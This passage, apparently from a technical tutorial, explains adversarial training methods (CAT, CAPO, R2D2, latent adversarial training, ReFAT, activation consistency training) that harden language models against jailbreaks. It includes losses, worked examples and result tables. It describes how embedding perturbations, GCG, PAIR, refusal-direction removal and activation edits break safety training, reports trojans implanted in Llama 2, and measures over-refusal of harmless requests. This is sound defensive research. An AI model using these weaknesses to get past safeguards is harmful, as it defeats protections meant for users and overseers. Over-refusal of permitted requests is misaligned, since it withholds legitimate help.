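$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)]\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the earlier tokens. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was in the original model. A larger β at the first five positions makes it shrink sooner there. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one, and it still learned harmless tasks about as well in most cases. Someone with their own copy of the weights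 would just use the ordinary loss.

Once outsiders have the weights, whether through a public release, a leak or installation on a customer's machines, any remaining protection has to be in the weights. The model has to keep refusing when someone alters its activations, and ideally after they fine-tune it, which is what defences against those edits aim for. If a developer couldn't accept the consequences of a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning, neither filters nor refusal training can justify releasing the model.

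## Writing the training objective and running one training step

When outsiders have a model's weights, its protection has to come from training. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT) in 2024, and most later methods build on it. CAT's inner loop searches for a small change to a harmful prompt's embeddings that makes a harmful answer likely, and its outer loop trains the model to refuse despite the change. Because CAT searches over embeddings, it needs at least 299 times less compute than R2D2, an earlier method from Mazeika and colleagues that trains on adversarial text generated by GCG.

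### What goes into a batch

Each harmful example consists of a harmful prompt x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. Xhonneux and colleagues used HarmBench's training data, with "Sorry, I can't do that" as the safe answer every time. They also trained on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, using seven benign examples for each harmful one. A batch of 64 therefore contains 8 harmful examples and 56 benign ones.

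### Searching for the perturbation

The inner loop leaves the weights alone and solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } i} \; \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)$$

where f is the probability the model gives an answer, x + δ stands for the prompt's embeddings after the change, and δᵢ is the change to token i. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, re-ran CAT on six models and wrote out each search step as

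$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left[\delta_i + \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}\right], \qquad g_i = \nabla_{\delta_i}\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)$$

The search starts from zero and, at each step, moves each token's embedding a distance η in the direction that most increases the probability of the harmful answer. If the total change is longer than ε, the projection Π shortens it to ε. Xhonneux and colleagues used the sign of each gradient entry instead of the normalised gradient. The search took ten steps in both papers.

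The right size for ε depends on the size of the embeddings, which differs between models. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set it as a fraction of the average embedding length: 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B. If the average length were 2, a fraction of 0.05 would let each token's embedding move by up to 0.1. For Gemma 2B and Phi-3 Mini, the paper gives 0.1 in the main text but 0.3 in CAT's table of settings. Anyone repeating those runs should try both, because tripling ε allows a much stronger attack.

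#### Why the search is targeted

An untargeted search, like the one for images, would only make "Sorry, I can't do that" less likely, which can happen without the model giving a harmful answer. For example, one perturbation might lower that sentence's probability from 0.70 to 0.01 because a politer refusal becomes more likely, while another lowers it to 0.05 and raises the probability of the harmful answer to 0.30. A targeted search would choose the second, but an untargeted search would choose the first, and the model would then train against a harmless change of wording.

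CAT uses the same perturbation for the toward and away losses. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that a separate search against the safe answer might suit the toward loss better, but it would need more computation and they did not try it.

### The three losses

The outer loop keeps δ* fixed and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_t\underbrace{\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)\big]}_{\text{toward}} + \alpha_a\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}} + \alpha_r\underbrace{\big[-\log f_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)\big]}_{\text{retain}}$$

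averaged over the batch. Here x_b is a benign prompt and y_b its normal answer, which the search doesn't touch. The toward loss falls as the safe answer becomes more likely, and the away loss falls as the harmful one becomes less likely. The retain loss, which most papers call the utility loss, falls as the model becomes more likely to give the normal answer to a benign prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues set the toward and away weights to 0.5 and the retain weight to 1.

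The away loss has no minimum. Halving the harmful answer's probability lowers the loss by 0.69 whether the probability was 0.3 or 0.0003, so training could go on suppressing an answer the model would practically never give. In early experiments this loss tended to dominate, and models that over-optimised it stopped answering benign requests. Xhonneux and colleagues saw similar problems with the toward loss and gave each of them a cut-off c:

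$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}' & \text{if } \mathcal{L}' > c\\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}' & \text{if } \mathcal{L}' \le c\end{cases}$$

Once a loss L′ falls below its cut-off c, its gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its usual size. The cut-offs were 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss (−7.5 for Llama 2). Training therefore mostly stops raising the safe answer's probability once it reaches 61%, and mostly stops lowering the harmful answer's once it drops to 0.7%. If the code averages log probabilities over tokens, as training libraries often do, these percentages apply to a typical token instead of the whole answer.

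The formula printed in the paper reverses the two cases. Taken literally, it would nearly switch off the toward loss when the safe answer is unlikely, which is when that loss is most useful. The version above matches the paper's appendix, which describes clamping values below the threshold.

Fu and Wang found the original cut-offs too strict and relaxed them to 1 and −3, so that training eases off at 37% and 5%. They measured answer quality by win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model, after correcting for length. Vicuna 7B's win rate fell from 76.9% to 23.6% with the original cut-offs and to 36.7% with the relaxed ones. Relaxing the cut-offs helped four of the six models, made almost no difference to Llama 2, and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 52.5% to 45.7%. Mistral 7B still dropped from 91.0% to 15.8% with the relaxed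 cut-offs, so cut-offs alone do not protect benign performance.

### One step in numbers

The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. The last column uses the same perturbation as the middle one, and the weight update is larger than a real one would be.

| | Clean prompt | After the search | After the weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the safe answer | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
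| Probability of the harmful answer | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the benign answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Toward loss | 0.36, cut off at 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| Away loss | −6.21, cut off at −5.00 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Retain loss | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Weighted total | −1.33 | 1.81 | 0.74 |

On the clean prompt, both safety losses are already past their cut-offs, so the model would learn almost nothing from this example. The perturbation moves them back above the cut-offs, where they produce full gradients. The total loss after the search is 0.5 × 3.00 − 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.92 = 1.81.

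The update lowers the total to 0.74. The rise in the safe answer's probability and the fall in the harmful answer's probability contribute equally, and the benign answer becomes slightly less likely. But the search fitted δ* to the old weights, so when this prompt comes up again, a new search will probably find a different perturbation that raises the harmful answer's probability. Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the process for 780 updates in a typical run. Fu and Wang ran 60, which took about 16 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

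### Updating the weights through LoRA

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With rank r = 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so together they have 524,288 numbers to train, about 3% as many as W. The constant a scales the change to W. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

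The optimiser updates A and B using gradients from all three losses. Xhonneux and colleagues put these adapters on every linear layer and stored the model in 4-bit precision to save more memory. Fu and Wang adapted only the embedding layer and the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others. They used rank 64 for the query and key matrices and rank 1,024 for the embedding layer.

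A developer should merge the product BA into W before release. If the adapters ship as a separate file, anyone can get the unhardened model back by not loading that file.

### Why the model refuses everything without the retain loss

The toward and away losses use only harmful prompts, so a model that refuses everything can score as well on them as one that refuses only harmful requests. Refusing everything is probably easier to learn, since it only requires raising the probability of one short sentence regardless of the prompt. The retain loss penalises refusals of harmless requests. In the example above, it would be 9.2 instead of 0.92 if the model gave the normal benign answer with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.40.

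Mazeika and colleagues had found that they needed this term to prevent blanket refusal. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, measured what happens without it, although their training losses differ from CAT's. They trained Llama 3 8B for one round against fresh attacks, with and without benign data, and counted how many harmless XSTest requests it still answered. Before this training, the model answered 80%.

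| Training loss | With benign data | Without benign data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, described below | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Supervised training on safe answers | 40.4% | 1.2% |

Benign data prevented the collapse under self-distillation, but the supervised model still became half as likely to answer. By the third round of supervised training, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of the harmless requests. A low attack success rate is therefore easy to achieve, and a buyer can learn little from it alone.

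The form of the away loss also matters. Mazeika and colleagues had minimised −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer, whereas CAT minimises log p. The gradient of the older loss with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which shrinks as the harmful answer becomes unlikely, from 0.43 when p is 0.3 to 0.002 when p is 0.002. The gradient of CAT's loss is always 1, so CAT needs a cut-off. With the older loss, Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model that was both robust and useful, even though the shrinking gradient might be expected to harm benign performance less.

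### CAPO: a reference model in place of benign data

Benign training data can itself shift the model's answers on unrelated tasks, so Xhonneux and colleagues also proposed continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), which uses no benign data.

CAPO starts from the sum of the toward and away losses, which is the negative of the margin

$$m_\theta(x+\delta^*) = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)}$$

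CAT increases this margin until the cut-offs intervene. Preference learning instead measures the margin against that of a frozen copy of the original model, f₀. The usual starting point is to maximise the expected reward of the answers while penalising divergence from f₀, with a weight β on the penalty. The best possible model then gives each answer z a probability proportional to

$$f_0(z \mid x)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}$$

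where R is the reward. Dividing this expression for the safe answer by the same expression for the harmful one cancels the normalising constant. What remains is that the trained model's margin should exceed the original's by (R(y) − R(ŷ))/β. If the safe answer is worth half a unit more, the target is 1/(2β), which is the one used in identity preference optimisation (IPO). CAPO adds the perturbation on the trained model's side only:

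$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = m_\theta(x+\delta^*) - m_0(x)$$

The paper prints a minus sign in front of this loss. An older method, direct preference optimisation, uses that sign because it maximises log σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function. This loss is a square, so minimising its negative would drive h away from its target. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) repeats the minus sign when restating the loss, so the sign is worth checking when implementing the loss from either paper.

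With the illustrative numbers from the table, the original model's clean margin is ln(0.70/0.002) = 5.86. After the search, the margin is ln(0.05/0.30) = −1.79, so h is −1.79 − 5.86 = −7.65. Xhonneux and colleagues list β = 0.25 for their Gemma and Phi-3 runs, which makes the target 2 and the loss (−7.65 − 2)² = 93.1. After the weight update, h rises to −5.45 and the loss falls to 55.5. The loss would reach zero when the safe answer, under attack, is about 2,600 times as likely as the harmful one, compared with 350 times for the original model on the clean prompt.

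The reference model sees the clean prompt. If it saw the perturbed one, its margin in this example would also be −1.79, and the training target would be met once the safe answer was only 1.2 times as likely as the harmful one. Xhonneux and colleagues also report that perturbing the reference model's input made training unstable in the older form of the loss. They suspect the clean log probabilities are already roughly the right ones to aim for.

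The CAPO paper says the reference model prevents collapse by implicitly keeping the trained model close to the original. This is only partly convincing, because the loss compares the two models on harmful prompts alone. The loss stops rewarding further change once h reaches the target, which limits how far the weights need to move, but it doesn't measure whether that movement also makes the model refuse a benign request, such as one for a story. In the original experiments, CAPO models answered between 64% and 100% of a small set of harmless requests, so the reference model is a weaker safeguard than the name "preference optimisation" might suggest.

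### Whether the search is doing the work

CAPO could improve robustness simply because it adds preference training on refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2B with the same loss but no perturbation. They also tried searching for the perturbation in a single step, with length equal to the ball's radius. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points. ARC is a set of school science questions with easy and hard versions.

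| Inner search | GCG success | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 |
| One step | −62.5 | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| Ten steps | −52.5 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 |

Without the search, GCG failed on only one more request out of 40, which is no real improvement. Phi-3 Mini did slightly worse than before under the same test. This is good evidence that the perturbations matter, and it fits the worked example, in which the clean prompt produced almost no gradient. The same preference training without attacks raised the ARC scores by about ten points, but adding the attacks eliminated that gain, a drawback the headline figures don't show.

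The one-step search did at least as well against GCG as the ten-step one, with slightly larger losses elsewhere. Since the search takes up most of the computation, a developer could save a lot of computation by using one step. However, this result comes from one small model and one attack, so I would expect a careful developer to try both before relying on the one-step search.

#### The correlation with GCG

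Training on embedding attacks helps against text attacks only if models that resist the first also tend to resist the second. Xhonneux and colleagues compared models by the attacker's loss under each attack, which is higher when the harmful answer stays unlikely. They found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075, and concluded that embedding attacks could be a reliable substitute for GCG that takes much less compute.

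That correlation was computed from only four models. With four data points, the p-value of a correlation equals one minus its absolute value, and 1 − 0.9925 is exactly the reported 0.0075. Three or five points would give a different p-value. All four models were versions of Gemma 2B trained with CAPO, probably the four in the paper's test of different values of ε. In that test, the model with the highest GCG loss, about 14.9, scored zero on MMLU. A model that broken would give any specific harmful answer a low probability under any attack, and one such data point can produce a high correlation by itself.

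Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason for the transfer. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and train it against perturbed embeddings. An attacker then alters the last M of the N examples in the prompt by up to ρ each. They prove that the error is at most of order

$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} + \text{a constant}$$

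where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. For a given matrix, a larger training radius ε makes the first term smaller. So perturbing embeddings can protect against changes to the original input, at least in this toy model. The result is an upper bound, though, and the real error could behave differently. The step from linear regression to jailbreaks is also an analogy.

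### The robustness results, in 2024 and since

The results on actual text attacks are better evidence than the correlation. This table gives attack success rates for three of the five models in the 2024 paper and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
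| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% | 64% |

Training on embeddings clearly helped against text attacks that the models never saw in training, but CAT did nothing for Phi-3 against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, and little for Mistral. CAPO did better against PAIR on all three models. Xhonneux and colleagues found that Mistral trained with CAPO also refused about a third of the harmless requests, so some of CAPO's advantage may just be a greater tendency to refuse. Most of these requests share HarmBench's blunt phrasing, which makes them a harder test than everyday use.

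In the same paper, an embedding attack with no limit on its size still broke every model, including those that had been adversarially trained.

Later attempts to repeat the training gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues retrained both methods from the public code and averaged the attack success rates across plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model | No added training | CAT | CAPO |
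|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 6.3% | not tested |

CAT made a large difference to the two models that initially had little resistance and almost none to the two Llama models. GCG alone succeeded on 22.5% of requests against the retrained Llama 3, up from 10% against the original. CAPO protected Mistral much less than it did in 2024, with GCG succeeding on 55% of requests here compared with 20% then. Fu and Wang had more success with CAT on Llama 2, cutting GCG's success rate from 41.0% to 23.6%, but they used different attacks, test requests and cut-offs. A developer will probably have to tune the method for each model and may not get the published results.

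### Giving more weight to the examples that still fail

One possible weakness is that CAT and CAPO average the adversarial loss over examples, so a few that still fail can get lost among many that the model already handles. Zhang and colleagues replace the average with

$$\tau\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}\Big)$$

and call the method WARDEN. Its gradient weights each example in proportion to $e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}$. With losses of 1, 1 and 4 and τ = 10, the hard example gets 40% of the weight, not much more than a third. With τ = 1 it gets 91%. The method can recompute τ for every batch from a limit on how far the weights may depart from uniform.

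This lowered CAPO's average attack success rate on Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6%, with little change in benign scores. On Zephyr, the rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered dropped from 97.5% to 47.5%. Reweighting can therefore make training more effective without a new attack, but it can also make a model refuse more harmless requests.

### What one fixed safe answer leaves untrained

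Reweighting doesn't help with continuations that the loss doesn't cover. The toward loss covers one sentence, and the away loss covers one harmful answer, token by token. If the model starts a different harmful answer, neither loss directly controls what comes next. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently. Two models can then have the same training loss even though one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. Real models share weights between openings, so the proof shows that the loss alone doesn't rule out either behavior, but not which one training will produce.

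Their experiments suggest that the gap is real. They examined a Qwen 2.5 14B model trained by distributional adversarial training. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, which adds more varied harmful prompts to continuous adversarial training. In 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, the model gave the same refusal 99.66% of the time. Other refusals had become far less likely than before training, so the model had learned to repeat one sentence more than to refuse in general. Its direct refusals disappeared within eight tokens of a compliant opening. After that, it mostly produced broken text and sometimes complied.

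Akhondzadeh and colleagues replace the fixed answers with adversarial self-distillation. The model writes its own answer to an attacked prompt, while a frozen copy reads the original request and predicts the next token at every position in that same answer. If p is the trained model's distribution over next tokens and q the frozen copy's, the loss at each position is roughly

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

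The loss is large where the attacked model assigns high probability to a continuation that the frozen copy finds improbable. Suppose that partway into a harmful answer, the attacked model continues with probability 0.9 and switches to a refusal with probability 0.1, while the frozen copy assigns these 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15, and training makes the refusal more likely. The same loss, computed on benign prompts, serves as the retain loss. The method depends on the frozen copy being likely to switch to a refusal, and for Llama 3 the researchers added an instruction telling it to refuse.

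With self-distillation, the combined attack success rate was 14% on Qwen, compared with 44% for Hu and colleagues' model, and 8% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 47%. Self-distillation had an advantage in this comparison because its training included the same kinds of attack as the test, such as GCG and PAIR. Its Qwen model also answered only 31% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 84% before training, while Hu and colleagues' model answered 50%.

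## Where to apply the perturbation: text, embeddings or hidden activations

Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings, but the inner loop could also search over real text or the hidden activations of later layers. Users could send the attacks found in text, but finding each one takes a lot of computation. Perturbed activations are faster to find and may mimic the effects of jailbreaks nobody has written yet, though many of them correspond to no text.

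| Method | What training perturbs | How it finds the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Text added after the request | GCG search |
| CAT and CAPO | Embeddings | Gradient steps |
| Latent adversarial training | Hidden activations | Gradient steps |
| ReFAT | Hidden activations, along the refusal direction only | Fixed formula |
| Activation consistency training | Wording of the request | Stored jailbreaks |

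### Training on real text

R2D2 uses the same kinds of loss as CAT but trains on GCG suffixes made of real tokens. Running a new GCG search for every example would take far too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes and improves some of them slightly as training goes on.

*MixAT* tested the released R2D2 model and a released CAT version of Zephyr 7B, both derived from the same Mistral base model. The last column is the combined attack success rate over plain requests and six attacks.

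| Training | GCG | Persuasive rewording | Human-written jailbreaks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Zephyr 7B) | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 45% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 5% | 40% | 5% | 70% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely but did much less against the other two attacks. All its training attacks were requests followed by a suffix of optimised tokens, and its robustness seems mostly limited to that form. CAT, which used no suffixes in training, was slightly weaker than R2D2 against GCG but much stronger against human-written jailbreaks.

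The results for PAIR are too inconsistent to rank R2D2 and CAT. *MixAT* found that PAIR broke R2D2 on 7.5% of requests and CAT on 42.5%, but Xhonneux and colleagues had earlier found 40% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT. The two tests may have used different requests, and PAIR's strength presumably depends on how the model that rewrites them is set up.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation from the embeddings to a later layer. They split the model into f, the layers up to a chosen point, and g, the layers after it, and trained with

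$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

One aim of perturbing hidden activations is to fix failures that a developer doesn't know about. Later layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does, so a perturbation there may trigger a failure without anyone having to find an input that causes it.

As with the original min-max formula, a low worst-case loss would cover unknown attacks within the allowed set. Here that includes any jailbreak that has as many tokens as the plain request and moves the request's activations by no more than ε. Choosing ε is difficult because nobody knows in advance how far future jailbreaks will move the activations, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to set it.

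They used an untargeted search and clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the unperturbed batch, which keeps the search out of regions the model never uses.

To test the method on language generation, they implanted eight trojans in Llama 2 7B Chat, each a keyword that made the model produce a fixed nonsense response. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing layer 4 of 32, without showing it the keywords. This removed the trojans better than perturbing embeddings did on one dataset, but worse on another with the same trojans. In some runs, either kind of training entrenched the trojans further. When used to make the model forget undesirable text, the method matched or beat embedding perturbations on both datasets.

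The evidence is mixed, and none of it concerns jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues left to later work. They trained on perturbed activations to prepare the model for unfamiliar inputs, and they say they were not trying to resist an attacker who can alter activations. A model trained this way may therefore not be robust to such an attacker.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) later developed a version with a targeted search, like CAT's. *MixAT* compared it with CAT on three models, using the public code for both. The KL version keeps the model's predictions on benign prompts close to the original model's, and the SFT version trains on ordinary benign answers.

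| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% |
| | Latent, KL | 45% | 85% | 97.5% |
| | Latent, SFT | 20% | 27.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% |
| | Latent, KL | 17.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| | Latent, KL, as released by its developers | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | CAT | 5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| | Latent, KL | 27.5% | 42.5% | 75% |

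On Llama and Qwen, latent training gave a lower combined rate than CAT, mainly because it resisted rewritten requests better. It was worse against GCG in every retrained model. The SFT version looks best on Zephyr, but its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its apparent robustness probably comes from damage to the model.

The released Llama model is a good result for latent training, but *MixAT* reports that it could not be reproduced with the published code. *MixAT* also found the method hard to tune, because small gains in robustness on Zephyr brought large losses elsewhere. Casper and colleagues had reported similar difficulty with their untargeted version, which was sensitive to the choice of layer and needed more configuration than perturbing embeddings.

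### Removing the refusal direction during training

A search over activations has thousands of dimensions to explore. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, skip the search and perturb only the refusal direction, whose removal largely switches off refusal. Their method is called ReFAT. For each harmful training request, it replaces the activation h at a layer with

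$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h + \bar r$$

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and r̄ is the average component of harmless prompts along it. For example, let the refusal direction be the first of two axes. If a harmful request has activation (3, 2) and harmless requests average 0.5 on the first axis, the result is (0.5, 2). The request now looks harmless on that axis, and the model has to learn to refuse it using the information that remains.

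The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it for every batch from random samples of harmful and harmless prompts. ReFAT takes far less computation than GCG because it calculates the perturbation directly from a formula. Yu and colleagues report that it made three models considerably more robust to a range of attacks while preserving their ability to answer questions.

The method assumes that real jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. To check this, Yu and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks on 400 HarmBench requests against Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each successful attack, they measured how the activations moved between the plain request and the jailbreak. For all four attacks, the movement on average pointed away from refusal much more than chance would predict. This test is broader than that of Arditi and colleagues,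 who studied a single suffix on one small model.

They also restored the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, and the attacks largely stopped working. This second result is limited evidence of how the jailbreaks work, because pushing a model along the refusal direction makes it refuse even harmless requests. Restoring a high value could therefore defeat a jailbreak however it worked.

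Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared it with 99 random directions of the same length, measuring how much each reduced the model's preference for refusing. This is a weak comparison because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction. Many directions could therefore reduce that preference more than all 99 random ones without being close to the worst. A gradient search would be a fairer test.

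Anyone implementing that comparison should also check the score, which the paper prints as the log probability of refusing divided by the log probability of complying. Both logs are negative, so this ratio rises when refusal becomes less likely. The log of the ratio of the two probabilities matches the paper's description.

ReFAT is attractive for open models mainly because it trains against an edit that attackers with the weights use in practice. Its main limitation is that it covers only one activation direction, and an attacker who can alter activations can search the others.

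### Matching activations on attacked and clean prompts

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, change the text but compute the loss on activations. Each training pair has a plain harmful request x and a jailbreak x′ that asks for the same thing. The loss is

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(x')[\ell,t]-h_0(x)[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

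where h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model, ℓ runs over every layer and t over the last few tokens that the two prompts share. These are usually about six tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. By that point attention has already brought in information from the request. Training therefore pulls the model's internal state after the jailbreak towards its state after the plain request, which it would normally refuse.

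The method needs no example answers, but it relies on the original model refusing the plain request. If the original model complies, training makes the new model comply with the jailbreak too. The pairs stay fixed during training, so the method has no inner loop and is closer to refusal training than to the min-max formula. Shah and colleagues used only about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 benign prompts for each model.

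They compared the activation loss with an output-level version, which trains the model to give the same answer to the jailbreak as to the plain request. For a model that reasons before answering, the output-level version requires imitating hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. The activation loss takes the same time to compute regardless of the reasoning's length.

The attacker in the table is a separate language model, which Shah and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model in turn. It had 40 attempts at each request and succeeded if any of them produced a harmful answer.

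| Model | No defence | Output-level training | Activation training | MMLU before | MMLU after activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

These are strong results against an adaptive attacker, especially from so little data, although the models lost between 2.7 and 7.9 points on MMLU. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with text concluding that it should comply, all five models still refused at least 98% of the requests, while most of the models with output-level training complied. This is probably because activation training changes the model's state before the reasoning begins.

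However, this attacker worked only through text and saw only the answers, which is level one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with gradients might do better, and one of their experiments suggests that an attacker who can edit activations would. They averaged the change that training had made to the activations of Qwen3 8B and subtracted it while the model ran. At the strongest setting, the defended model complied with most jailbreaks. The effect was less clear-cut on some of the other models. The method therefore looks promising for a closed service, but on Qwen3 8B, anyone who has the weights can remove most of the defence.

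### What each option costs

Xhonneux and colleagues counted how often each method runs the model. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes gradients.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per attacked example | 2,565 | 10 | 10 |
| Backward passes per attacked example | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 64 |
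| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update on one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The totals look wrong at first. Multiplying R2D2's passes per example by its updates and batch size gives about 1.3 billion, eight times the printed total. But they make sense if the search runs only on part of the batch. If a of the B examples are attacked, the search takes s passes for each, and the weight update takes two passes per answer, then one update takes

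$$a\,s + 2B + 2a$$

passes, because each attacked example has both a safe and a harmful answer. With 32 of R2D2's 256 examples attacked, this gives 82,816 passes per update and exactly the printed total. CAPO attacks all 64 of its examples, and its total also matches exactly. CAT attacks 8 of 64, which gives 237,120 passes, about 1% more than the paper prints.

The 299-fold reduction in the paper is R2D2's total divided by CAPO's. Dividing R2D2's total by CAT's gives about 700, so "at least 299" is correct for both methods.

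The saving in money is much smaller. *MixAT* estimated the cost of training Zephyr 7B, using the time that Mazeika and colleagues reported for R2D2 and its own runs for the other methods. The MixAT method applies embedding perturbations to requests, some of which are reworded to be persuasive.

| Training | Updates | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 | 128 (A100) | $192 |
| CAT | 760 | 13 (A100) | $20 |
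| Latent, targeted | 100 | 1.7 (H200) | $8.30 |
| MixAT | 300 | 2.1 (H200) | $10.60 |
| MixAT with GCG on a tenth of the examples | 300 | 16 (H200) | $80.20 |

On these figures, CAT takes about a tenth of the GPU time of R2D2. The two papers' timings are hard to reconcile. R2D2 would need 871 hours on one A100 at 1,567.8 seconds per update, not 128, and CAT would need well under an hour at 3.2 seconds per update, not 13. Differences in code and hardware probably explain some of this. A developer budgeting compute should rely on the measured GPU time of whole runs and expect to save a factor of ten, not several hundred.

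Latent training is the cheapest run in the table because it made only 100 updates, but each update cost about 8 cents, compared with under 3 cents for CAT.

A company that can train its own model could easily afford any of these sums. *MixAT* found that costs rise roughly in proportion to model size, so even R2D2 on a model with 32 billion parameters might cost less than $1,000. The cost of computation matters more when a developer must repeat training many times to find good settings, or wants a much more thorough search than R2D2's. Adding GCG to a tenth of the examples made a MixAT run more than seven times as expensive, which would be a serious burden over dozens of runs.

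### Why training on vectors helps against text

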